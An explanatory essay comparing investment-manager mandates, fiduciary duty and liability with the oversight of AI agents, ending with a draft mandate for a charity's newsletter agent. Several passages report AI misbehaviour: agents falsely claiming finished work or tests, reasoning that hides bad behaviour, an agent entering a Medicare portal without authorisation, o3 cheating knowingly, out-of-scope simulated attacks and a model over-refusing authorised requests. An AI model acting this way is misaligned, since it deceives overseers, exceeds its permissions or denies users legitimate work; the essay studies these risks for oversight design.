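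To judge whether luck could explain the record, an analyst can calculate a t-statistic, which divides the average difference by its standard error. After n years, the standard error is the tracking error divided by √n, so

t = IR × √n

A manager with no skill has only about a 2% chance of a t-statistic above 2, so analysts often treat 2 as the point where luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Setting t to 2 gives the number of years this should take:

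n = (2 / IR)²

A manager with an information ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years of returns before the average outperformance is two standard errors above zero. With a ratio of 0.3, it takes 44 years. If the 3% in Unilever's agreement with Mercury was a tracking error, the agreed figures imply a ratio of about 0.33 and a period of 36 years. Unilever's trustees dismissed Mercury after 15 months. In one of the CFA Institute's samples, most managers are expected to beat their benchmarks by at least 0.35 percentage points a year after fees. A manager who beat the benchmark by exactly 0.35 points a year, with a tracking error of 2 points, would need about 131 years.

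Even these figures are optimistic. After 16 years, a manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has only an even chance of a t-statistic above 2, because luck can push the result either way. An 80% chance would take about 32 years. Few managers keep the same staff and methods for that long, so the record might describe people who have since retired.

The rolling 12-quarter periods in the CFA Institute's samples are much shorter. A client who fired every manager trailing the benchmark after three years would lose about 19% of those with a true information ratio of 0.5 and keep half of those with no skill. Measuring returns monthly or daily doesn't help much, because the precision of the estimated average depends on how many years the record covers.

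Risk can be measured sooner than performance can be judged. A year of daily returns is enough to estimate tracking error with a standard error of about 5% of its value, provided that the prices are up to date and the returns behave reasonably normally. The trustees could discover within months that a manager who had promised a tracking error of 3 points was running one of 6. Short-term reviews are therefore better at showing whether the manager is following the agreed strategy than whether the strategy works. The CFA Institute's sample similarly treats short-term shortfalls as unimportant unless they suggest that a manager has failed to carry out the strategy.

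The formula also assumes that the differences in return are roughly normally distributed. If a fund sells protection against crashes, its t-statistic may be highest just before it loses most of the money.

### What happens after clients hire and fire

In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, Goyal and Wahal (2008) examined 8,755 decisions to hire investment managers, made by about 3,400 American pension plans and similar institutions between 1994 and 2003. The managers had typically beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin in the three years before they were hired, but on average they did not beat them afterwards.

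Goyal and Wahal also examined 869 dismissals. Institutions fired managers for poor results but also for other reasons, such as a merger or the departure of important staff. After dismissal, the managers mostly matched their benchmarks, and some beat them. In about 400 cases, the researchers could compare the fired manager with its replacement. The institutions would have earned about the same if they had kept the old manager, and avoided the cost of switching.

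The most likely explanation is that many of the hired managers had been lucky and many of the fired ones unlucky, and that luck doesn't persist. In a later study, *Absence of Value* (2009), Stewart, Neumann and colleagues similarly found that the investment products institutions added money to went on to do worse than the ones they withdrew it from. Clients who pay for expert help don't seem to do much better. Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez showed in *Picking Winners?* (2016) that consultants' recommendations moved a lot of money between managers of American shares, but they found no evidence that the recommended products performed better.

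These studies don't show that clients should never fire a manager. The threat of dismissal may make every manager work harder, and comparing fired managers with their replacements can't measure that effect. Dismissal also protects a client from a manager who breaks the mandate or lies about it, and trustees can often establish within weeks that this has happened. Clients have a much stronger case for dismissing a manager who has broken a limit and hidden it than one who has had three bad years.

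### Evidence about AI agents

A client reviewing an AI agent can have much better evidence than one reviewing an investment manager. Software can record every email the agent sends, every file it opens and every payment it attempts. The agent may also do the same kind of task hundreds of times, so the secretary doesn't have to wait 16 years to judge its work. Suppose 5% of the agent's replies to applicants contain a mistake. If the secretary checked 400 replies chosen at random, they would probably find an error rate between 3% and 7%. At two minutes per reply, the check would take about 13 hours.

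A complete record can be too long for anyone to read. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an opinion piece from a law firm, imagines one adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 accounts run by AI, and concludes that this person effectively cannot judge any single decision. In an eight-hour day, the adviser would have less than three seconds for each account. Random samples solve part of this problem, but they can miss rare cases like the bereaved applicant's.

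Reviewers could also look for patterns. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post on AI in portfolio management, recommends that investment committees track how often an agent operates close to its limits, when people override it and how its behaviour changes as markets change. This could reveal that a portfolio is slowly becoming too concentrated through trades that each look harmless. The secretary could count how many applicants the agent turns away each week and investigate if the number doubles.

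According to the same post, firms tend to widen an agent's limits to reduce overrides and then never tighten them. The client therefore needs a record of changes to the system as well as of the system's actions. The post's example is Two Sigma Investments, which settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025 after a researcher altered its live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight.

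Large samples can also be less informative than they look, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then n copies provide as much information about the average error rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 10. If one copy misreads letters from parents who write in Polish, the others probably do too, and a month with no Polish letters would reveal nothing about it. Replacing the copy that made the mistake with another copy of the same model is also pointless, whereas a new human manager at least brings a different set of weaknesses. In return, one mistake tells the secretary what to search for in all the other records, and a correction can fix every copy at once.

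Recent research gives good reasons not to rely solely on an agent's summary of its own work. Models' explanations of their decisions often leave out factors that demonstrably influenced those decisions, and agents have sometimes claimed to have finished work or run tests when they hadn't. Reading a model's written reasoning can still help to detect bad behaviour. But if developers train a model until its reasoning looks harmless, it may learn to keep behaving badly without revealing this in its reasoning.

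An agent's summary deserves about as much trust as a risk report that the portfolio manager could have edited. The email service should keep the record of what the agent sent, and the agent should not be able to change it.

### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. If a client's portfolio had fallen by 10% on 18 June, Article 62 would have required the portfolio manager to tell the client that day.

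The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. An investment firm already values the portfolio every day, so it only has to compare two numbers to detect a fall. There is no equivalent number when an agent accesses something it shouldn't, so someone first has to recognise that the access was a problem. Investment firms can also be slow to report their own mistakes, as distinct from market falls. Western Asset took 22 months to tell most of its affected clients about the miscoded certificates.

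OpenAI discovered the access in August. Depending on the exact day, discovery took 44 to 74 days and reporting took another 10 to 40. A reporting deadline could greatly shorten the second delay but would not affect the first, which calls for better monitoring. A company may want to investigate before it alarms anyone, but it can send a brief warning first and the details later. European data protection law works roughly like this, and normally gives organisations 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data to notify the regulator.

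The Medicare case also differs from a market loss in who needed to know. An investment manager notifies the client, who bears the loss. In the Medicare case, the government whose portal the agent had entered needed the warning, and a rule modelled on Article 62 would not have required anyone to tell it. If the scholarship fund's agent sent an applicant's medical records to the wrong school, a prompt report to the secretary would not be enough, because the applicant should hear about it too.

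### Revoking authority over unfinished work

When the scholarship trustees dismiss an investment manager, they tell the custodian to stop accepting the manager's instructions. The manager can then make no new trades, but the fund must still honour those already agreed. If the manager agreed on Friday to buy £50,000 of bonds and the trustees end the mandate on Monday, the custodian still has to pay for the bonds on Tuesday. If the manager was moving £500,000 from shares into bonds and had sold the shares but not yet bought the bonds, the fund is left with too much cash. The trustees can see this in the custodian's record, and a new manager can buy the bonds.

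An AI agent's unfinished work can be harder to find and repair. Suppose the trustees extend the application deadline, and the secretary revokes the agent's authority after it has told only 200 of the 500 applicants by email. That is less fair than if the agent had emailed nobody.

The secretary first has to make sure that the agent has stopped. Telling it to stop isn't enough, since the secretary may be revoking its authority because it misunderstands or ignores instructions. The email service and the bank should refuse its requests and those of any agents to which it has passed on work. If every action is checked, as Ibrahim and Li propose, cancelling the first agent's authority could stop the others immediately. But a permission may keep working until it expires if the service doesn't check whether it has been cancelled. Emails that the agent has scheduled for next week may also go out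 unless someone cancels them.

The secretary then needs a list of what the agent has started and promised, taken from the email service's records instead of the agent's memory. Some tasks can stop, others need someone to finish them, and a few need an apology. An applicant who received a promise while the agent was working for the fund may reasonably expect the trustees to keep it. The applicant may also keep writing to the agent until someone explains that it no longer acts for the trustees.

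How to finish the work depends on why the secretary is ending the arrangement. If the agent is only slow, the secretary could let it send the remaining 300 emails and nothing else. Investment clients can do much the same with a manager whose results are disappointing. If the agent has been inventing deadlines, the secretary should send the emails personally, even if this takes all afternoon.

Some of these problems are easier to prevent than to repair. The agent could draft all 500 emails and let the secretary release them together, so that an interruption during drafting leaves every applicant with the same information. The secretary could also revoke the agent's access in May, before the applications arrive, and check what it can still send.

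## Duties, pay and liability behind the document

Revoking a mandate stops a bad manager from doing further harm, but a client also needs the manager to behave well in situations the mandate doesn't mention. To cover every situation, the scholarship trustees would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, instructions if ten facts about the markets and the fund mattered and each could take three values.

In economics, a complete contract specifies what to do in every possible case. Every real mandate is incomplete, partly because nobody can foresee or describe all the cases. In *Fiduciary Discretion*, Smith and Lee (2014) argue that the gaps are also useful, because a client hires a manager for the manager's judgement and a contract that dictated every decision would waste it. Smith and Lee quote the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who thought a detailed contract "would be silly" for long,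 complex work when the client can't measure effort and the results may reflect luck, conditions that describe active fund management quite well.

### How loyalty and care fill the gaps

The law can limit a manager's discretion by removing powers, but this also rules out trades that would benefit the client. Modern law therefore relies more on fiduciary duties, which leave the manager the power and let a court examine how the manager used it.

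Smith and Lee describe discretion as what remains after several layers of restriction. For the fund's bond manager, the first layer is the general law, which forbids acts such as trading on inside information. The next is the contract, which might forbid bonds rated below BBB−. The duty of loyalty then rules out some choices that both the law and the contract allow, such as buying an overpriced A-rated bond from a company the manager secretly owns. The manager may choose any remaining option, although professional custom and concern for reputation will influence the choice.

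In American law, almost every contract includes a duty of good faith, which is weaker than a fiduciary's duty and requires the parties to respect the deal they made. A bank with "sole discretion" to waive a borrower's default can still put its own interests first, within limits. A fund manager with the same freedom must respect the client's interests as well as the deal. Smith and Lee argue that loyalty mainly forbids self-interested conduct that wrongs the client. Laby goes further and wants fiduciaries to adopt the client's ends.

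Easterbrook and Fischel treat loyalty as a substitute for the terms the parties would have agreed on if bargaining were easy. Smith and Lee object that this encourages judges to write detailed rules after the event. Suppose the manager keeps a bank's bonds during a scare and the bank fails. A judge who asks what rule the trustees would have wanted for failing banks will find it hard to ignore the outcome. Smith and Lee would have the judge ask only whether the decision fell within the manager's discretion, even if a better decision now seems obvious.

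Judges need a standard for loyalty, and Smith and Lee think they should take it mostly from industry customs and social norms. This works well if the industry behaves decently, but custom is a poor guide if most dealers sell their clients unsuitable products.

The duty of care covers competence. A manager who forgets to check that enough bonds mature before September has been careless but not disloyal. Courts usually call both care and loyalty fiduciary duties, while many scholars regard care as part of the ordinary law of negligence. The trustees need both duties because an honest mistake can cost the fund as much as a selfish decision.

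### Lehman Brothers and the Australian councils

An Australian case shows how these duties can protect clients whose written limits failed to protect them. Grange Securities, a dealer that Lehman Brothers bought in 2007, sold complex investments to local councils, charities and churches. The councils were investing public money and wanted little risk. According to Mondaq's *High standard of care when dealing with unsophisticated investors and public funds* (2013), an official order specified which credit ratings made an investment acceptable. The councils bought individual products from Grange between 2003 and 2007, and in 2007 some also signed Individual Managed Portfolio agreements, which let Grange invest on their behalf.

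The products were synthetic collateralised debt obligations, or SCDOs. The buyer of an SCDO receives interest but bears part of the losses on a long list of companies' debts, without owning them. Suppose the list covers 100 companies in equal amounts, each default costs 60% of that company's amount, and the council has agreed to bear losses between 5% and 6% of the total. Eight defaults cost 4.8%, so the council loses nothing. The ninth takes the total to 5.4%, and the council loses 40% of its money. The tenth takes it to 6%, and the council loses the rest, whereas it would have lost only 6% if it had spread the same money equally across the 100 companies' bonds.

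Bright Law's *Lehman Brothers (Grange) mislead Councils over CDO's* reports that Grange used the investments' high credit ratings as a major selling point to its cautious clients. But a credit rating doesn't measure whether a council could find a buyer for the investment in a crisis.

In September 2012 Justice Steven Rares ruled for Wingecarribee, Swan and Parkes, the three councils that had brought the case on behalf of the others. He found that Grange had misled its clients and breached its fiduciary duty. Grange's duty to give sound advice conflicted with "its own interest in earning very large fees or profits", according to the judgment, quoted in domain-b's *Court orders Lehman to compensate Australian investors* (2012). A firm needs the client's informed consent to such a conflict, and Grange didn't have it.

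The conflict is worse when the dealer has discretion. If Grange had bought a note for $98,000 and offered it to a council for $100,000, a council that made its own decisions could at least refuse. Under a managed portfolio agreement, Grange could be the seller and also decide for the buyer, and an official list of acceptable ratings would not prevent this.

Discretion was not essential to the result, since Parkes never signed a managed portfolio agreement and still won. The councils claimed that Grange had owed them fiduciary duties since 2003, four years before the managed portfolio agreements, according to Money Management's *Insto class action opens door to 'investment regret'* (2012). The duty therefore came from the relationship between an expert adviser and clients who relied on it, and the written mandate was only one form of that relationship. But this part of the ruling is less secure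 than the rest, because Lehman's appeal concentrated on the claims without managed portfolios and the parties settled before a higher court could decide.

A contract can also sometimes exclude fiduciary duties. In 2007 the same court accepted that Citigroup had excluded them in its agreement with a large company it was advising on a takeover. Small councils relying on a dealer's expertise were in a much weaker position than that company.

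The councils won the case but didn't recover all their losses. They sued in 2007, and the court approved a settlement only in December 2013, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Wingecarribee Shire Council v Lehman Brothers Australia Ltd (In Liq) (No 9)* (2013). By then Lehman's Australian company was in liquidation. The case covered 72 organisations, and another 287 clients had similar claims. Insurance provided $48 million for all of them, but the organisations in the lawsuit alone had lost over $200 million, according to Makdap, which also describes a proposal to return up to half of their money. The claim might never have reached court without a litigation funder, which provided critical financing, as Omni Bridgeway's *IMF Australia plaintiffs win against Lehman Brothers* (2012) explains.

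### Licences, capital, insurance and reputation

Since lawsuits are slow and the defendant may run out of money, regulators also try to prevent harm. In most countries a firm needs a licence to manage other people's investments. The regulator checks the firm's managers, finances and controls before granting the licence, and can withdraw it later. The risk of losing it gives a firm with many clients a strong reason to obey rules even when no single client would sue.

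Licensed firms must also keep some capital of their own, though often very little compared with what they manage. In the EU, a portfolio manager that doesn't hold clients' money needs at least €75,000. A larger firm needs the highest of that amount, a quarter of its annual fixed costs, and 0.02% of the assets it manages. For a firm managing €10 billion, 0.02% is €2 million, while a mistake that cost clients 1% of their money would lose them €100 million. Capital therefore mostly helps a failing firm to close in an orderly way, and insurance is more likely to compensate clients.

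Insurance has gaps too, since it usually doesn't cover deliberate fraud and the insurer may dispute what its policy covers. The Federal Court of Australia (2011) recorded that, in the Lehman case, the insurers at one point refused to treat settlements under the liquidators' own scheme as covered claims. Insurance can also make firms less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage.

Reputation may matter more than any single penalty, since a manager who cheats one client can lose the others. But clients choose managers largely by recent returns, which may reflect luck, and they can react only to misconduct they hear about. Western Asset settled with the SEC over its miscoded certificates in 2014 and was still in business when the SEC brought another case in 2026.

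### Why pay is hard to get right

A client could try to make the manager care about results by tying the fee to them, but most managers charge a percentage of the assets. At 0.5%, the scholarship fund's manager earns £15,000 a year. If extra research raised the fund's return by a percentage point, the fund would gain £30,000, but the manager's annual fee would rise by only £150.

Giving the manager a larger share of the gains and losses seems like the obvious solution. Stoughton (1993), in *Moral Hazard and the Portfolio Management Problem*, showed that in theory it may not make the manager work any harder. Suppose the manager puts £x into shares and receives a fixed fee plus a fraction α of whatever the shares earn or lose compared with cash. Let μ be the expected difference between the returns on shares and cash, let σ be its standard deviation, and let k measure how much the manager dislikes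 risk. The manager then chooses x to maximise

αxμ − (k/2)α²x²σ²

The first term is the expected bonus and the second is the cost of the risk to the manager. The best choice satisfies

αx = μ / (kσ²)

The right-hand side doesn't contain α. If the client doubles the manager's share of the gains and losses, the manager halves the investment and keeps the same personal exposure. For example, a manager with a 1% share might hold £3 million in shares, but would hold £1.5 million with a 2% share. In both cases a 1% rise in share prices earns the manager £300, so finding out whether shares will rise is worth no more to the manager than before.

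In *Does It All Add Up?*, Admati and Pfleiderer (1997) found a similar problem with fees that depend on beating a benchmark. If the benchmark holds £1 million in shares, the manager adds £1 million to the holding they would otherwise have chosen. This cancels the benchmark's effect on the manager's risk, and the fee gives the manager no extra reason to do research. The client also ends up with £1 million more in shares, whether or not that suits them.

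These results depend on the manager being free to change the size of the investment. Gómez and Sharma (2006) found that a larger portion of the returns does encourage more research when the manager faces limits on short selling. A cap on the amount held in shares can have the same effect. If the manager above holds the maximum allowed, £2 million in shares, a 1% rise in their value earns the manager £200 at 1% of the returns and £300 at 1.5%. Written limits can therefore make a fee a stronger incentive, as well as preventing harm directly.

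Stoughton's solution was to pay the manager partly for accurate forecasts, with a penalty based on the square of the error. In his model, this can overcome the problem, but few clients would want to negotiate such a contract.

Managers who share gains but not losses also have an incentive to take more risk. Suppose a manager with no skill receives 20% of any gain on £3 million. If returns are normally distributed around zero with a volatility of 10%, the expected bonus is about £24,000. Doubling the volatility to 20% doubles the bonus to about £48,000, while the client's expected return before fees stays at zero. A manager who dislikes risk may choose not to take more, but American law still generally bars advisers from taking a share of ordinary clients' gains, with exceptions for wealthier clients.

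### Alignment as incomplete contracting

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the objective a developer gives an AI system with an incomplete contract. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round the vase, knowing that the employer wouldn't want it broken and that other people would disapprove.

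The worker's contract didn't mention the vase either, but laws, customs and shared expectations supplied the missing term, and courts could enforce some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think alignment research should study how to build AI that can use these outside sources to fill gaps as people do. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) suggests fiduciary duty as one legal tool for this, since it already governs agents whose contracts can't specify everything.

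Current language models know much more about human norms than the robot does, because they have learned from text. An agent answering the scholarship fund's letters probably knows that it shouldn't mock an applicant's spelling, even if nobody told it. But METR's tests of o3 suggest that knowing what the user wants isn't enough, since the model said the user wouldn't want it to cheat and cheated anyway. A fund manager who knows the right thing to do also has licences, clients and money to lose by not doing it.

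### Which supports an AI agent lacks

The table compares how the duties, pay and liability behind a mandate apply to an investment firm and to an AI agent that does office work, such as handling the scholarship fund's correspondence.

| Support | Investment firm | AI agent doing office work |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The regulator can stop the firm from managing money | Answering a charity's letters needs no licence |
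| Capital | The firm must keep some money of its own | The software owns nothing |
| Insurance | An insurer may pay for negligent mistakes | The charity's policy may help, but some insurers now exclude AI |
| Reputation | A scandal can drive clients away | The provider may lose customers, but the software loses nothing |
| Pay | Fees can reward better work | The provider receives the fee |
| Lawsuits | Clients can sue the firm | An injured person must sue a company or a person instead |

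Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling an agent (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) "might not be effective" for AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret and work at great speed and scale. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which methods are off limits or when the agent should ask for consent.

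His doubts about incentives are well founded. Developers do use rewards to shape a model's behaviour in training, but this is more like forming a manager's character than paying the manager. Stoughton's problem doesn't arise in the same way, because software gains no leisure from doing less work. The agent's provider, though, can have a similar motive to skimp. Suppose it charges the scholarship fund a flat monthly fee, and a careful reply costs it 10p in computing while a hasty one costs 2p. It saves £40 if the agent sends 500 hasty replies instead of careful ones. If it charges per message, it earns more when the agent sends unnecessary messages.

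Monitoring looks more promising than Kolt suggests, at least for simple work, although someone still has to read the records. The usual enforcement can't work against the agent itself, because fining software that has no money would have no effect. But someone can cut off its access or change how it works, which may prevent a repeat more reliably than fining a person would.

### Building the controls into software

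Desai, a professor of business law, and Riedl, a computer scientist, are more optimistic in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and ask how software can prevent each one without threatening the agent with penalties.

Desai and Riedl's main example is the application programming interface, or API, through which one program sends requests to another. An agent ordering a pizza sends a request specifying the pizza and the address, which the restaurant's software accepts or rejects. Critics have worried about an agent ordering 1,000 pizzas by mistake, but the restaurant can refuse such an order or ask for confirmation, whatever the agent intended. Desai and Riedl think this protection is arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on a human agent.

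This resembles a custodian refusing an unauthorised transfer, but the restaurant designs its API mainly to protect itself. A rail company's API would sell the scholarship fund a ticket for a train that arrives after the interview. An API also controls only agents that use it as intended, and GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on targets outside its scope are a reason not to assume that agents always will.

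Desai and Riedl accept that computer science currently lacks an equivalent of fiduciary loyalty. They propose adding loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest to value alignment, the training that steers a model towards acceptable behaviour. They also want agents to explain their plans before acting, so that users can stop mistakes. This could work well for booking a holiday but would be less useful for 500 letters, because a secretary who had to read 500 explanations would still be doing much of the work.

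### What AI providers promise

If AI agents can't owe duties, the companies that provide them could accept those duties instead. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a report for the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, examined the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the companies accepted defined duties of loyalty and care. Their terms warned users not to rely on the output for professional advice, disclaimed warranties and limited the companies' liability. More expensive versions generally offered more capacity but didn't change these terms.

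Most of the consumer terms didn't explicitly deny that the provider was the user's agent, but some business terms did. OpenAI's business agreement describes the company and its customer as independent contractors. Greenwood considers this normal commercial caution rather than bad faith, and points out that companies selling software to law firms often accept a limited agency role. Under American case law, a lawyer's communications with a third party can stay confidential if the third party is the lawyer's agent, so law firms need suppliers that will accept this role, and suppliers do so to win the business.

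Greenwood proposes that companies selling AI agents promise specific behaviour in their contracts, such as disclosing any payment that influenced a recommendation. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini what duties it had, then tested it on 47 scenarios. Another AI model scored its responses as meeting those duties in 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In some of the failures, GPT-4o mini was too cautious and refused requests that the user had authorised. The test provides little evidence about loyalty, because only three scenarios involved a relevant conflict of interest.

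Specific promises are easier to test and enforce than a general duty, but they leave gaps. Suppose a provider promises that no seller's payment will influence the agent without disclosure. The agent could still favour the provider's own travel service, which pays nothing. A general duty of loyalty would cover this even if nobody had thought of it when drafting the contract. The councils benefited from this feature of fiduciary law.

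### Whether trustees may delegate to AI

Palkowski thinks the Uniform Prudent Investor Act probably lets American trustees delegate investment to AI. But Brown argues in *AI and trusteeship* (2025) that in English law, the Trustee Act 2000 assumes delegates are legal persons who can bear responsibility. On his reading, trustees may use AI for operational tasks, such as keeping records and analysing markets, but cannot delegate their discretion to it.

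Other scholars go further than Palkowski. According to Brown, Anselmo Reyes thinks AI could become an acceptable trustee with human "protectors" to assist it, and Zhaoyi Li thinks AI may one day take on fiduciary duties in companies but would keep a human involved. Brown replies that neither proposal gives AI legal personality or relieves human trustees of their responsibility.

He also argues that trustees need judgement that current AI lacks. One of his examples is a 1987 case in which an estate owned almost all the shares in a hotel company. One heir was entitled to 46/80 of the shares and asked for them directly. A majority stake brings control, so it was worth more than 46/80 of the total value. The court had the trustees sell the shares to be fair to the other heirs. This is weaker support for his conclusion, since a language model could plausibly identify the value of control. His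 point about legal responsibility would hold even if AI had excellent judgement.

The two positions also differ in whom the beneficiaries can sue. The American Act's protection for trustees who delegate with care is reasonable when the agent is a firm that owes its own duty of care. If the agent is only software, and its supplier has accepted no duty, the beneficiaries could lose their claim against the trustee without gaining one against anyone else. A court could avoid this by treating the supplier as the agent, or by treating the AI as a tool and its decisions as the trustee's own. Brown's reading leads to the AI being treated as a tool, which probably protects beneficiaries better, although the reading is less favourable to the use of AI.

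### Who pays for an AI agent's mistakes

The natural reply to Kolt is that software doesn't need to be punishable, because a court can hold the company behind it liable. EU investment law already works this way. Under Article 54(1) of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, a firm remains responsible for suitability when it uses an automated system to choose a client's investments.

Courts can reach a similar result without a special rule. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Some businesses accept responsibility without a lawsuit. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who honoured the wrong prices that their software had quoted to customers.

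Making the company liable gives it a reason to test and supervise the agent. Article 54(1) works especially well because the firm behind the algorithm already has a licence, some capital and a regulator. The scholarship fund has no such backing when it uses an agent for letters. If the agent mistakenly promises £2,000 grants to 50 people, the fund may have to pay £100,000 or disappoint them, and the trustees will want to recover the money from the provider.

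The provider's terms may prevent the fund from recovering most of its loss. Suppose a mistake loses the fund £100,000, the fund pays the provider £20 a month, and the contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees. The provider would owe at most £240 and the fund would bear the other £99,760. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit, but the trustees would have to risk legal costs to find out whether they would. The limit also weakens the provider's reason to prevent the mistake, though less so if the same fault could affect thousands of customers at once.

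People outside the contract may have even less protection. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and can make its manufacturer liable without proof of negligence. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as a student missing out on a grant. In most American states, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the transaction if the agent gave no chance to correct it, but this rule doesn't cover mistakes made by the agent.

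Suppose the fund's agent wrongly tells a student that she isn't eligible for a £2,000 grant, when she would have had a one in five chance of getting it. She might have a claim against the fund, because it answered her question and could expect her to rely on the answer. But the lost chance is worth about £400, which is less than a lawyer would probably charge, and no litigation funder would back the claim. She would also have to discover that the answer was wrong before she could bring one.

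## Writing a mandate for an AI agent outside finance

A charity that can't count on recovering its losses from an AI provider has to prevent most of them itself. Suppose a charity restores ponds in one English county and wants an AI agent to run its monthly email newsletter from January to June. The charity gives the agent £5,000 and asks it to widen the newsletter's readership. The charity has five trustees, a part-time manager and 1,200 subscribers, most of whom live in two market towns.

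"Widening the readership" could mean finding more readers or different ones. People like the existing readers are probably the cheapest to attract, so an agent aiming only for more readers would advertise in the same two towns. The trustees decide they mainly want readers from the rest of the county, where most of the neglected ponds are.

They also have to define a reader, since an agent could double the list of addresses without adding anyone who reads the newsletter. They settle on "active readers", people who signed up themselves and have clicked a link in, or replied to, at least one of the last three issues. Last year the charity gained about 20 active readers a month without an agent, so it would probably gain 120 in six months anyway. If the agent meets a target of 600 new active readers but doesn't exceed it, the £5,000 will have bought about 480 extra readers at roughly £10 each.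 The trustees can decide now whether that is a good use of the money.

### The draft

| Part | Clause | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Interest more people in restoring the county's ponds, especially people outside the two towns | Judgement |
| Measures | Gain 600 active readers by 30 June, at least 300 of them outside the two towns | Software |
| Measures | Lose no more than 1% of subscribers after any issue | Software |
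| Permitted actions | Write the newsletter, edit the sign-up page, buy advertisements, answer readers' emails and offer articles to local papers | Software |
| Forbidden actions | Send bulk emails to anyone who did not sign up on the charity's own page | Software |
| Forbidden actions | Publish a photograph of a child without a parent's written consent | Person |
| Forbidden actions | Mislead anyone, or exaggerate what the charity has achieved | Judgement |
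| Spending | Spend no more than £5,000 in total, £1,000 in a month or £250 at once, and pay only approved sellers | Software |
| Spending | Sign up to nothing that lasts beyond 30 June | Person |
| Facts about the charity | Take dates, places, names and results from the manager's fact sheet, and ask if one is missing | Person |
| Asking first | Get the manager's approval before sending each issue, and hold the issue until it arrives | Software |
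| Asking first | Ask about anything that could embarrass the charity, expose someone's personal details or tie the charity to another organisation | Judgement |
| Reports | On the first of each month, list spending, new readers by district, departures and complaints, using the bank's and the email service's records | Software |
| Review | On 31 March the trustees compare the results with the measures, read 50 of the agent's emails and reconsider the limits | Person |
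| Revocation | The manager or the chair can cut off the agent's email, website access and payment card at any time, and all access ends on 30 June | Software |

Software can check eight of the 15 clauses, but the agent could meet all eight with a dull newsletter that people click on only to enter a prize draw. The trustees therefore have to read some of the agent's work to judge whether it is any good.

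The manager approves every issue because an email can't be recalled once it reaches 1,200 inboxes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, classifies sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible, and calls for much tighter control over irreversible steps. Six approvals at half an hour each would take the manager three hours. The agent still has discretion over what to write about, where to advertise and how to answer readers.

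### A cheap mailing list

In February a marketing firm offers the agent the email addresses of 20,000 "local nature lovers" for £240 and won't say where it got them. No clause mentions mailing lists. The price is under the £250 limit, and if 1% of these people accepted an invitation to sign up, the charity would gain 200 readers for £1.20 each.

The draft prevents the purchase anyway, because the firm isn't an approved seller and the card declines the payment. Even if the firm gave the list away, the email service would refuse to send bulk emails to people who hadn't signed up. That restriction also keeps the charity out of legal trouble, because British rules generally require consent for marketing emails to individuals, and the exception for a charity's own supporters doesn't cover strangers on a list. Gmail also asks bulk senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3%, so if 1% of the 20,000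 complained, the newsletter might start landing in the junk folders of long-time subscribers.

The firm then offers to send the invitation itself, so the charity would never hold the addresses. This looks a lot like buying an advertisement, which the agent is allowed to do. The agent could ask the manager to add the firm to the list of approved sellers, and a busy manager might agree without looking closely. That leaves only the clause about embarrassment and personal details, which depends on the agent noticing a problem.

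Tomašev and colleagues call this weakness a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking once they accept someone's authority. They want AI agents to notice when a request is technically allowed but doubtful enough to question. The trustees can't be sure that their agent will do this, but they can add a question to the seller approval form about where the seller's audience came from. The manager would then see a blank or evasive answer before approving the seller.

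### A new purpose

In April the trustees vote to stop restoring ponds and to help households prepare for floods instead. The agent still passes its software checks, because every advertisement continues to attract people interested in ponds at a reasonable price. By June it could reach its target with 600 people who signed up for work the charity no longer does.

An agent that reads its instructions for their purpose, as Laby thinks a fiduciary should, would realise that the trustees probably don't want more advertisements about ponds. But it shouldn't start writing about floods yet. A charity in England and Wales normally needs the Charity Commission's consent to change its purposes, so the vote may not take effect for months. The agent may also have learned of the vote from a forwarded email that is mistaken or forged. It should pause the pond advertisements, which it can easily restart,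 and ask the manager what to do. Meanwhile, it should carry on answering readers.

This event shows that the draft doesn't specify who can change it. English trust law requires a manager's contract to cover any later version of the client's policy. The charity needs a similar clause and a way for the agent to recognise a genuine new version. For example, the agent could follow only the version in a folder that the manager and the chair can edit but the agent can only read.

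The new version would also need different measures. An honest announcement of the change might lead 10% of subscribers to leave, and leaving should be easy. If the 1% limit still applied, the agent would have a reason to hide the news at the bottom of the page.

### Agents in charge of whole businesses

Nobody has tested this draft, but several agents have received real money and a business to run. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a month in which one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses. Under its instructions, the agent owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published part of the instructions set no minimum price and no limit on discounts.

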